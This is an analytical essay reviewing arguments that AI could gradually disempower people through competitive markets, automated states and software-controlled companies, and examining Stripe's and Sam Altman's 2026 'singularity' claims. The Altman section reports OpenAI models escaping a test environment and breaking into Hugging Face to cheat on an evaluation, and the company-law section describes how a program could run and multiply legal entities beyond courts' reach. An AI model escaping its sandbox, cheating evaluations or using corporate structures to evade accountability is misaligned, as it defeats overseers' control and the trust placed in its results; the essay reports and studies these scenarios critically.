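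Critch tells this story in three versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In the third, banks automate and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs. All three end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who leads, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins. Marx's mill owners are in much the same position. If Critch is right, fixing or closing one company would achieve little, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

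Readers of the post asked why companies whose AI did what shareholders wanted would ruin the air those shareholders breathe. An automated company can produce as efficiently as its rivals and still spend some of its profit on people. Whether it can afford to depends on the share it gives up. Suppose one company reinvests all its profit and grows by 10 percent a year. A rival that spends 1 percent of its profit on people grows by 9.9 percent a year and is only 9 percent smaller after a century. A rival that spends 10 percent ends up 60 percent smaller. In an enormously rich economy, keeping everyone comfortable might take well under 1 percent, so competition wouldn't have to starve anyone.

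Critch replied that the pressure would come from the need for speed. If an AI can make a deal in a minute and the board takes a day to approve it, the company takes more than 1,400 times as long as a rival whose board has stopped checking. Every board might prefer that all of them kept checking, but any board that did so alone would fall behind. This is a more convincing danger than the cost of feeding people. It is still unclear why AI systems that served their owners well wouldn't warn them, or negotiate a truce with one another. Critch thinks they could fail to reach such a bargain, as people often do, and wants researchers to work on that problem.

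### When markets and states stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to the whole of society. They think people keep the economy and the state serving human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a product, and partly just by being needed. Companies and governments depend on people to get things done, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

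| What people supply | Influence it gives them | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Wages to spend, and the power to strike or leave | AI and robots |
| Taxes | Governments benefit when citizens prosper | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders | Automated weapons and surveillance |
| Officials | They use judgement in applying the law | AI administration |

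In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Companies mostly produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of those wages would disappear, and companies would sell to whoever had money instead, including other companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live well but have little say, and a worse one, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

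Several pressures favour replacing human workers with AI, even if nobody wants the result. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, but have few such obligations for AI. People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for that job, which makes the AI harder to do without. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for laws that favour more of it.

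Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil as evidence about the state. Their governments need little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can ignore everyone else. This pattern is real but has exceptions. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. However, Norwegians still pay high taxes and staff their own army and civil service, and under full automation a government would not need their taxes or their labor.

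One obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. The example of pensioners offers some reassurance, because they do little paid work but governments in rich countries still spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as the government can't easily ignore or abolish elections, which depends a good deal on who controls the automated police.

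*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that served them faithfully might give them more real control over their lives. An investor with a good AI adviser may indeed get more of what she wants than one who picks shares badly, but that is less reassuring if she can no longer dismiss the adviser. The reply also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. This has often worked, as in Polanyi's examples, but the workers in those cases could strike. People who wait until their labour no longer matters will not be able to press their demands that way.

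Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, new technologies have provoked movements, bans and conflicts that changed their course. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, but he is a bit unfair to them. They do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Neither side can say how strong the resistance would be. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* welcomes Kulveit and colleagues' paper and finds all the known options for avoiding disempowerment horrible.

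### Could software run a company?

American law may already come close to letting a program run a company on its own. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a method that the law professor Shawn Bayern devised. Somebody sets up a limited liability company (LLC), which has fewer formal requirements than a corporation, under an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The program now controls a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and hire lawyers.

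The last step is the doubtful one, because Delaware generally dissolves an LLC that has no members unless someone acts to continue it. Using an ordinary corporation instead wouldn't solve the problem, since Delaware requires directors to be human.

If the method worked somewhere, the program could use its company to create others. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Yampolskiy quotes, notes that forming a company can take as little as an hour and seventy dollars. A program with copies in three countries would survive if a court in one of them closed its company there. Yampolskiy adds that it could set up a company to carry out an illegal plan and then cease to exist, leaving nobody to punish. A million dollars would pay for more than 14,000 companies at seventy dollars each. But a new company comes with no money, customers or computing power, so dividing a business into thousands of companies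 makes it harder to catch but no richer. Banks also ask who controls an account before they open one, although cryptocurrency offers a way around them.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most states could make AI systems legal persons but shouldn't. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Businesses don't need the change either, since the law already recognises contracts that programs make and holds users to their programs' mistakes as if they were their own. That rule works well as long as there is a user, but Bayern's method removes the user, so legislators who agree with Chesterman have good reason to close the loophole it relies on.

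Closing it would not stop AI from running companies in practice. An owner who signs whatever the software produces gets nearly the same result without any legal trick, and the companies in Critch's production web still have human boards. In these cases, courts can at least hold a person responsible. Delaware's courts already expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their companies, and they could extend that duty to decisions that directors leave to AI.

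*Maybe the Singularity is Already Here*, a speculative blog post, claims that the singularity begins when AI systems become companies, with or without legal permission. It suggests that some investment funds may already exist for the benefit of AI. It gives no example, and its main argument is that nobody would know if such funds existed.

### Stripe's singularity

In August 2026 the payments company Stripe (2026) wrote to its investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Stripe called the word fuzzy and perhaps overworked. As evidence, it cited a sharp change in long-run trends, above all a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. It also announced that it was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a price of more than $8 billion.

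Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that the number of companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, had more than doubled since January. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 percent in a year, and the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median business from 2025 had at the same stage.

TechSpot remarks that Stripe is presumably using another definition of "singularity", and this seems clear from the letter. Stripe describes what Sandberg would call a phase transition, in which the growing quantity is the number of firms. It doesn't claim that machines have become more intelligent than people or that events are out of control. *The silicon god delusion*, a column from the *Financial Times* blog FT Alphaville, complains that the letter discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, and asks whether readers are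 supposed to imagine corporations as superintelligent beings that improve themselves.

Stripe also looks forward to a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, roughly ten times its present size. At the current growth rate of 3.1 percent a year, the economy would get there in about 75 years without any acceleration, so reaching that size would not by itself indicate a singularity.

Stripe's singularity is almost the opposite of Welch's, in which a few corporations end up owning everything. Stripe's letter describes its writers as "partisans of the small" who hope AI will help new businesses compete with established ones. The two could still be compatible if a million tiny companies all rented their AI from three suppliers and took payments through one processor, because those few suppliers would then have a great deal of power over the rest.

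### Altman's singularity

In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

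A year earlier, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* had already described AI that helps researchers build better AI, which is an early form of Good's loop. The essay also describes other loops. AI creates economic value, which pays for more chips and data centres, which run more powerful AI. Later, robots could build more robots, and data centres could help build more data centres. These loops are capital accumulation with machines doing the work, so to that extent Altman has turned the AI singularity into an economic one. According to The VC Corner (2026), a newsletter, he also credits the joint-stock company, more than any machine, with modern prosperity, because it let strangers pool their money and share risks.

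Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, object that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge. A machine must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They argue that today's models can't do the second, because training fixes their internal settings and they learn nothing permanent afterwards. This shows that a single model doesn't rewrite itself. But AI could still improve repeatedly if each model designed its successor, even if no model's own settings ever changed. The word has also never been as precise as Riemer and Peter suggest, since Vinge himself described several routes to a singularity.

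Their better point is that people still start and direct each round of improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reports that people choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. According to the article, Elon Musk says we are in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are only in its "foothills".

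The change of meaning makes the claim harder to test. Altman's version can begin while people are in charge and daily life looks normal, so almost any new AI ability can count as further evidence for it. Stripe and OpenAI also benefit if investors believe an extraordinary period has begun. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to prefer figures from other sources.

Belief in a singularity could have large effects even if the belief is false. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, and he compares it to a run on a sound bank. Stripe says it has operated since January on the assumption that the singularity has begun, and it has spent billions of dollars accordingly. If enough companies do the same, automation will arrive sooner.

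### More firms, but mostly of one person

National figures show a smaller change than Stripe's. Kahn reports that the Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed US Census Bureau data and found that the formation of one-person firms had risen by 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. The institute thinks AI agents now do work that founders would once have hired people to do. If that figure is right, most of the doubling at Atlas probably reflects Stripe's growing share of the market and the type of founder it attracts. Stripe itself says its customers grow fast partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose it.

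More firms also don't necessarily mean more output. A designer who loses a job and starts freelancing adds a firm but may do the same work as before. *The silicon god delusion* raises the possibility that many of the start-ups Stripe has found have no customers. The revenue figures count against this, at least for businesses that use Stripe. But new firms can take sales from older ones, in which case the economy as a whole gains little.

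A gap between what AI can do and what businesses do with it is normal. Axios points out that companies have to redesign how they work and employees have to decide when to trust the software, so even an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to change daily life. A new one-person firm has no old procedures to replace and no staff to retrain, which may be why the change appears in such firms first. On Critch's argument, larger companies would follow once these firms began to take their customers. So far, the flat figures for larger firms show that few founders are creating new ones, but they are little evidence of how far existing companies have automated.

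None of this shows that AI runs many firms. A one-person firm still has an owner who wants something from it, chooses what it sells and answers for it in court. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, including AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. A rapid rise in all three and a growing share of sales between automated companies would be much stronger evidence of an ascended economy than a large number of new incorporations.
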